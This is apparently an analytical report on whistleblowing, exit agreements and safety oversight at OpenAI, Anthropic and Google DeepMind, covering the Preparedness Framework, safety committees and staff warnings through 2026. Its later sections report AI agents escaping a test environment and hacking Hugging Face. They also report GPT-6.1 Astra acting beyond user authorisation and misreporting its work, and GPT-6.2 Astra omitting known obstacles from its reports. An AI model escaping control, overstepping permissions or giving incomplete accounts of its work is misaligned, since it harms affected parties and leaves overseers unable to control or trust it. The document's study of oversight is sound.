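The company acknowledged that it had put such terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the United States. It denied ever tying them to vested equity, began removing them in June 2024, and promised not to enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. The stakes were much lower than at OpenAI. A person who turns down severance typically loses a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not earned, while OpenAI's staff stood to lose years of pay that they had. But the secrecy had the same effect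 on outsiders, who could not tell a satisfied former employee from a silenced one. (The lifetime clause in some of Google DeepMind's British contracts did not come to light until 2026.)

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, so staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help them much, because it mostly protects reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them were legal. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles, parts of which Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted.

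| What the letter asked for | What OpenAI and Anthropic have done |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested pay | Largely adopted: both removed non-disparagement terms from their standard papers, and OpenAI gave up some of its control over share sales |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly adopted: both have anonymous internal reporting lines, and Anthropic's can reach its board |
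| A culture of open criticism, including in public, that still protects trade secrets | Partly adopted: Anthropic promised not to use old agreements against people who raise safety concerns, but confidentiality agreements remain at both companies |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed | Absent from the changes that either company announced in 2024 |

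A company gives up the most under the last of these, and the signatories tried to make it easier to accept. They agreed that staff should first use an anonymous reporting process, once an adequate one exists, and should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily. But the employee would still decide when the other routes had failed, and a company might fear that a disgruntled employee would decide too soon.

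Six of the 13 signed anonymously, four of them current OpenAI employees and two former ones. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The other named signatories were Kokotajlo, Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

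OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already gave employees ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's public allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation to The New York Times was that some OpenAI staff believed Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper safety approval. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain why they said so little. This is plausible, but outsiders could not check whether they were holding back something serious.

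### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI can also dismiss a critic without relying on an exit clause. In April 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its team on long-term AI risks. It disbanded the team a month later.

Aschenbrenner gave his side publicly that June, and Zvi Mowshowitz recounted it in *OpenAI #8*. When the board removed Altman in November 2023, Aschenbrenner declined to sign the staff letter demanding that the directors resign. He had also written a memo about what he saw as OpenAI's terrible cybersecurity. He shared it with the board after a major security incident, and the company admonished him for it. He believes OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a document he had shared with outsiders. He maintains that the document held no non-public information and that colleagues shared such documents all the time. He also says OpenAI told him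 it would have given him only a warning if not for the memo.

OpenAI says he leaked information. It later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employer that wants to remove a critic can often find a rule the critic has broken, particularly if most employees break it. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar documents, but OpenAI holds those records. Outsiders faced much the same problem when Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell. Aschenbrenner also faced a risk that Kokotajlo did not, because OpenAI's documents at the time let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

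### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about a formal complaint against OpenAI. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the seven-page letter, in which they alleged that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements had illegally stopped staff from warning regulators about the dangers of its technology. Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs* adds that the agreements allegedly made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards, and that the letter asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

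The complaint had a stronger legal basis than the open letter because the SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). OpenAI's best public defence had been that it never took anyone's equity. That defence is much weaker under these rules, because a threat can discourage people even if no one carries it out. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit papers.

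Senator Chuck Grassley followed up on 1 August by asking Altman for copies of the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how often employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Having to request permission identifies employees to their employer before they report.

### What still ties people to the company

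By the end of May 2024, OpenAI had apologised, dropped the clause and released most of the people bound by it. Hilton, who had strongly criticised the agreements, considered the matter mostly moot, though he saw some legal ambiguity and ways OpenAI could still retaliate.

CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former OpenAI employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, compared with $10 million for current staff, and typically had to wait months longer to sell. Former employees who had joined competitors were in a separate category. OpenAI said that it had to share sensitive financial information with everyone in a tender offer, and that separating out former staff avoided delays for current employees. Both are ordinary business reasons, and Doug Brayley, a lawyer, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over their shares. But someone considering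 whether to criticise OpenAI would have noticed that the company held that discretion.

OpenAI gave much of it up later that June, and its critics have since got most of what they had asked for on this point. CNBC (2024) reports that the company set the same sales limit for current and former staff, let people who worked for competitors take part, and promised not to force anyone to sell their equity back. Current staff would still come first if sellers offered more shares than investors wanted. Fortune (2024) describes looser rules in a sale that December, in which even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have been able to sell any OpenAI shares he held. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reports that former employees were also part of a planned $6 billion sale the following August.

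Unvested equity, which staff lose when they resign, is harder to deal with because employers use it to make people stay. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI ended the six-month wait before a new employee's equity begins to vest, partly to encourage new staff to take risks. A new employee who leaves after four months can now leave with some equity. But a researcher with three years of grants still to vest has as much to lose as before, and so does one at Anthropic, where Jacob Coxon's departure in September 2026 raised the question of unvested equity again.

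Vested equity also gives people a reason to avoid a scandal, though some still speak out. For *‘I’m just stuck’*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after the company's stock market listing. Ho said publicly that the leading AI developers were overvalued, even though a fall in OpenAI's value would cost him a large part of his savings. His argument drew on no company secrets, whereas a safety researcher's criticism often would.

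The former employee at METR thought that other pressures had always mattered more than the non-disparagement clause. Confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism based on what a person saw at work. An AI company can also become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce its secrecy rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers also hold back without any pressure because they want to be seen as neutral experts. Worries about future jobs probably add to this, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a researcher who publicly attacks one has to consider how the others will react.

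None of these pressures appears in an exit contract, so OpenAI could not have removed them by rewriting one. The law did little to offset them in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection" and that OpenAI backed down because of media coverage. A researcher with a less newsworthy story could not have counted on such coverage.

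## OpenAI's safety committees and the power to stop a release

Safety staff at OpenAI have a formal route for reporting a bad test result, and the committee at the end of it can stop a launch. At most steps along the route, however, the people who handle the result owe their positions to the chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the April 2025 version of the company's safety framework, describes the process. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, but still called the older one the foundation of its approach. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

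### From the testers to the chief executive

The framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

Suppose testers find that a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, which would put the model at the High level. The testers know the model better than anyone above them, and they usually work with a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. They are ordinary employees, so managers can reassign or dismiss them. The testers compare the model's scores with thresholds they set in advance and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments.

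The SAG can decide whether the model has reached the High level or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or work with outside experts. It weighs the test scores using a "holistic judgment" about how far to trust the tests. If it decides that the model is dangerous enough, it reads a second report, on safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

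The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. The chair makes the group's final decisions, and the role is expected to rotate. The SAG sees all the relevant material on each launch but can only make recommendations. The chief executive or the designated person decides whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept, and can do so without waiting for the SAG. OpenAI states "for the avoidance of doubt" that the group has no power to "filibuster".

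In the example, the SAG could disagree with the testers, or Altman could disagree with the SAG. The testers could at least find out, since any employee may ask for a summary of the results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework. Since September 2026, OpenAI has had a similar procedure for model misbehavior. Researchers report cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

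Management can also change the thresholds. The SAG reviews changes to the framework, but management decides on them. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. The 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. The announcement described stronger safeguards but still linked to the 2025 framework.

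### The directors' committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which the board formed in May 2024, is above the chief executive. Altman was a member until that September. By early 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had authority to delay a major release until it was satisfied about safety.

The SSC's powers became harder to remove in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit business under its control. It had wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have objected. OpenAI instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation (a company that pursues profit alongside a stated public purpose) that the nonprofit still controls, and both attorneys general agreed, on certain conditions, not to object.

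The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list the conditions. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. It can halt the release of a model even if the framework's thresholds would allow it, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects its members, and the company's directors, may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests. (The rule is for directors. The executives who make the first decision to release are not mentioned in it.)

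The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. The SSC can also demand reports from company leadership. These rights give the committee a good deal of formal access, but the information comes mostly through the executives it is supposed to check. If the SAG dismissed the testers' finding in the example above, Kolter would need to know enough to ask about it.

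Outsiders can enforce some of this. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. No one outside the company has comparable power over the SAG. Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, counted the SSC's power to halt releases and the rule about the mission as the restructuring's two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

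The two boards overlap, however. The conditions require only two directors, including Kolter, to sit on the nonprofit's board without also sitting on the company's, and OpenAI had a year to arrange the second. When the restructuring took effect, Altman sat on both boards. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", citing a lack of evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. One partial counterexample, from November 2023, ended badly for the board.

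### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Within days almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered them jobs. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

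Staff had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and the directors had barely explained why they dismissed him. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a tender offer that the crisis put in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal but then signed the letter against it.

A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI found, according to the company's summary, that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. The episode was therefore not simply a failed safety veto. Still, the directors' power depended on whether staff and Microsoft would accept its use. A future SSC that halted a valuable release would face them too, though it should meet less resistance, since delaying one model is much easier to accept than losing a chief executive.

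### Caputo's case for independent staff

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, drew a different lesson from the crisis, that a board can't check a chief executive if everything it knows comes from people the chief executive chose. Caputo was writing about the first version of the framework, under which a Preparedness team did the testing and reported to the SAG. If the team found a danger and the SAG dismissed it, the SAG could recommend no action, and the board might then have no reason to look further.

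Caputo's model was the independent agency, a government body that a president can't fully control. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, funds itself from interest on government securities. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can dismiss them only for cause. Caputo argued that without such protection, a president could have the Fed overheat the economy before every election. A chief executive with a launch date has a similar temptation to override a safety committee.

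The table sets Caputo's proposals against OpenAI's arrangements in late 2026.

| What Caputo proposed | What OpenAI has |
|---|---|
| Protection from removal for the SAG and the testing team | None in the framework, and SAG members need the chief executive's approval every year to stay on |
| Board ratification of appointments | None; the 2025 framework no longer mentions even the consultation with the board that Caputo found in the earlier one |
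| Money that does not depend on the company's growth | None for testers or the SAG, though the nonprofit has a claim on company resources |
| Safety staff who report directly to the board | Partly: the SSC can demand reports, but from company leadership |

The California agreement requires the company to lend the nonprofit staff, models and technology without charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC might be able to use this to have people of its own choosing check a result, though they would still be company employees with company shares.

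The reforms since 2024 have mostly strengthened the top of the structure, but Caputo's main complaint was about the middle. Caputo expected a committee to be ineffective if only the board was independent.

Caputo concedes that protected safety staff would slow decisions down, and that money spent on them can't go towards delivering the benefits of AI. American courts have lately been hostile to independent agencies on the similar ground that they get in the way of an elected executive. Caputo replies that a president at least serves the public, whereas a company also serves its investors. Outside regulation would still be necessary, and even well-designed institutions might fail, as the board did. OpenAI's one-year terms can also reasonably be defended because they bring in people with current knowledge. A member with a long protected term could be out of date or wrong, and nobody could do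 much about it.

### Disbanded teams and a disputed dismissal

Removal protection for individuals wouldn't help much if the company could dissolve their team. OpenAI has dissolved several.

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team, saying it was integrating the work more deeply across the company's research. The pledge had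 no schedule, and nobody outside management could enforce it. Only ten months of the four years had passed, so OpenAI could argue that it had not yet missed its target.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches human abilities. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and gave the members similar work elsewhere.

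According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its testing team, Preparedness, in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

A reorganisation can improve safety, for example by moving researchers next to the engineers who build the models they worry about. A count of closed teams also leaves out new ones. But a team with its own leader has someone who can ask for chips, object in meetings and remember what management promised last year. Caputo wrote in 2024 that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the old board was replaced, and those departures are harder to explain as reorganisation.

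In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led the product policy team, on the ground that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had told colleagues she worried about harm to users and doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

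No public evidence settles which account is right. The timing fits hers, but as with Aschenbrenner's dismissal, OpenAI holds the records. It is clearer that going through the SAG offered her very little. The framework covers only harms as severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An erotic chatbot falls far below that threshold, so her objection was an ordinary disagreement between an executive and her employer. The SSC's remit is wider, and California's conditions also require OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but neither protects someone who raises such risks.

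### The Hugging Face attack

The power to stop a release also cannot prevent harm that happens before it. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

California sued OpenAI and its nonprofit in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and put growth before safety. According to the state, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents.

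OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the state's allegations. If the one about missing information is true, it raises doubts about how well the 2025 settlement has worked, because OpenAI had promised the attorney general's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations, and the state ended up using subpoenas.

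The 2025 framework allows the SAG to review a model during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, but most of the procedure deals with deployment. OpenAI has since added earlier checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before employees could use it outside research and another before public release. The company wrote that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, wording that does not commit it to these steps.

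OpenAI made these expensive changes only after a public disaster. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, and its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company had previously been unwilling, reportedly, to give its Superalignment team the chips it had promised.

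### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that internal findings can stop a product came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had aimed to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for how it told them about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between finishing tasks and asking permission, since a model that stops to ask at every obstacle is not much use.

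OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of its own test results, whereas a thoroughly captured safety team would have found a way to call the model ready. The decision also seems to have gone beyond what the framework required, since the framework's three categories concern dangerous abilities and this model's faults were overreach and deception.

The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that OpenAI's executives will listen to testers, but not that the SAG or the SSC could have made them listen. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would have complained. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and the public explanation for the decision came from one of its own employees. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit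 for an apparently unilateral decision, but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's safety report, which says the new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This seems close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good grounds to judge this case milder, and it did publish the result, but the same management set the standard both times. A harder test would be a model that is dangerous to the public but appealing to customers, and ready just before a competitor's launch.

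### Anthropic's trust and its scaling officer

Anthropic has tried to solve the same problem with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees choose some of the company's directors, and under the original plan they would eventually choose a majority. They also elect their own successors, so Amodei does not control who joins them. The trust is closer to Caputo's ideal than the SAG is.

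Anthropic's trustees influence a launch mainly through the directors they have chosen, whereas OpenAI's SSC can halt a particular model. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it acknowledged that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI would have to warn a state attorney general before weakening the SSC. The trust has not had a public test like the one OpenAI's board faced in November 2023. Caputo cites the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who doubts that either company's structure will restrain the profit motive.

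Below board level, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has a stronger position than anyone on OpenAI's SAG. Under the company's October 2024 policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to send the decision, the testers' report and the feedback on that report to the board and the trust before releasing the model. OpenAI's framework lets the SSC ask for such material but doesn't require leadership to send it before every launch.

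Anthropic gave the job that month to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders and its chief science officer. A founder is hard to push aside and can tell Amodei things a junior researcher can't. But Kaplan also leads the science behind the models he must judge, and he owns a large stake in the company that sells them.

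## Public warnings by AI company staff in 2026

Jared Kaplan was one of more than 1,000 AI company employees who warned in July 2026 that the technology might soon advance faster than anyone could control it. Staff gave many such warnings that year. Some signed a petition, some resigned, and others voiced their fears publicly while keeping their jobs. A few did more than one of these things, with very different personal consequences.

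### A petition that executives signed

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

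The AI workers did not ask any company to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted a pause to be possible later, with a third party to back it up, but did not want one now.

A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The list had grown to 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic staff, 3.3% of OpenAI staff and 1.9% of Google DeepMind staff had signed by the first evening. The signatories included recruiters and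 salespeople as well as safety researchers.

Many of the petition's signatories were very senior. They included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Saachi Jain, who two months later explained why OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

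An executive's signature protects the staff below, who can hardly get into trouble for signing what their boss has signed. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, and some of those worked for Amodei. Senior support also limits what a petition can ask for. The "right to warn" letter of 2024 asked AI companies to give up some of their power over staff, and 13 people signed it. The 2026 petition made its only request to a government. Mowshowitz thought this was masterful drafting, because people who disagreed about how bad things were could all sign. Because the petition asked nothing of employers and much of this speech was authorised, the signatures are good evidence of what AI company staff fear but poor evidence of their willingness to oppose an employer.

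### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. He said he hoped to study poetry. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular commitment, and did not make clear what the company should do about his concerns.

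Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in an essay for The New York Times. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, and she thought advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements, keep them from influencing answers and keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow those rules, but she thought the company was building a business that would give it strong reasons to break them later.

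She objected to a product decision that outsiders could examine, and she proposed alternatives, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free access. OpenAI went ahead with the test. A resignation in September had a much greater effect than either of these two.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts on X. He was 27 and had worked for three years in total, first for OpenAI and later for Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He had also signed the July petition. Coxon was not internal safety staff. His job was to make models more capable through pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data.

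Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries the rest of the thread in Turkish translation. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but were racing to get there first because they believed that nobody else would behave responsibly. He considered this an arrogant gamble that a private company's staff should not start from their internal chat. He argued that anyone who accepted the race and tried to speed up safety research to match ought to be extraordinarily confident that no better course existed.

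Coxon was hopeful that American companies could agree to control the pace of AI development, and he thought the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more feasible. Preventing a global race, in his view, might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Most people probably felt that way, but Coxon did propose remedies, mostly to other researchers, whom he urged to use the moment to demand different conditions.

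The next day Coxon gave an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and staff there had to stay for six before any of their equity vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This partly answers the common charge that AI researchers talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, but he still held equity in OpenAI. He stood to gain from his own thread if frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, and to lose if it leads to strict regulation. Coxon gave up equity he would have started to own in November, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity he had already earned.

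Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. Axios called him a whistleblower, but the term fits loosely at best. He publicly warned of a danger, but he did not report a broken rule or a suppressed test result, or identify specific records for an investigator to request.

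Coxon's resignation post on X drew far more views than any earlier resignation. Axios counted over 115 million on 9 September and Fortune over 150 million a day later. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI had drawn. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) attributes the attention to existing public pessimism about AI and growing anxiety inside the industry. The post's content was not new, and Leike had been much better known among researchers, but Coxon was writing only weeks after AI agents had hacked Hugging Face.

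Amodei did not dispute the warning. On 12 September he published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that he also said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player and was criticising the industry's dynamic, not the company. This reading is generous, because Coxon's thread named Anthropic as one of two companies acting irresponsibly, though a company can be the most responsible in its industry and still act irresponsibly. Amodei's reply also did not address Coxon's sharpest criticism, which was of the belief that Anthropic must race because others can't be trusted.

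### Speaking without leaving

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X within hours that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic was trying its best (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

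Hubinger's statement about the plan is worth more than a guess at the size of the danger, which other people can also make, because he leads people who would have to come up with a plan. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Anthropic staff more shocking than the resignation. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, saw Coxon and Hubinger as accepting the same facts but disagreeing over whether the reasons for continuing were good enough to justify doing the work.

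Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising very capable models, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If he is right, that counts against the simplest account of capture at Anthropic, in which staff gradually stop believing that AI is dangerous. Staff could still be captured in a subtler way, if they keep believing in the danger but the belief stops affecting what they do.

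Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, recorded interviews with 22 people and had published 12 of them on frominside.ai when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project. All 12 interviewees were current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, still at DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and called that ridiculously high.

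Palisade concedes that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to take part, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon. A larger survey by AI Impacts, conducted in December 2024, found a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18% for the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent harm to humanity. Nanda's figure looks ordinary by comparison, though only about a tenth of the people approached for that survey responded.

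Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be wary of what she said because the lab pays her, as quoted in Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Disclosing a financial interest doesn't remove it, but it lets the audience take it into account, which OpenAI's secret exit agreements had prevented in the case of its former staff.

All these speakers kept to general statements. Hubinger gave a probability and an opinion about research progress, and Coxon described a culture. Neither published a test result or named a model that he thought the company should withhold. This kept them from breaching their confidentiality agreements, but, as Axios remarked, it also meant that outsiders could not check the warnings. An employer can tolerate such statements much more easily than a leaked evaluation, so being free to say that AI might kill everyone is weak evidence that an employee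 could safely disclose a failed test of an upcoming release.

### What the warnings changed

Several events after 8 September would probably have happened anyway. The table's entries on Congress and staff pressure come mainly from a New York Times investigation, which The Straits Times republished as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*.

| Development | Already under way | After Coxon's thread |
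|---|---|---|
| Executives calling for a slower pace | Anthropic asked for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and Altman spoke of a need to pace development in July | Amodei published his essay, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed |
| Staff warning the public by name | 867 people signed the petition by name on its first day | Hubinger and Marks replied to Coxon, and staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted warnings of their own |
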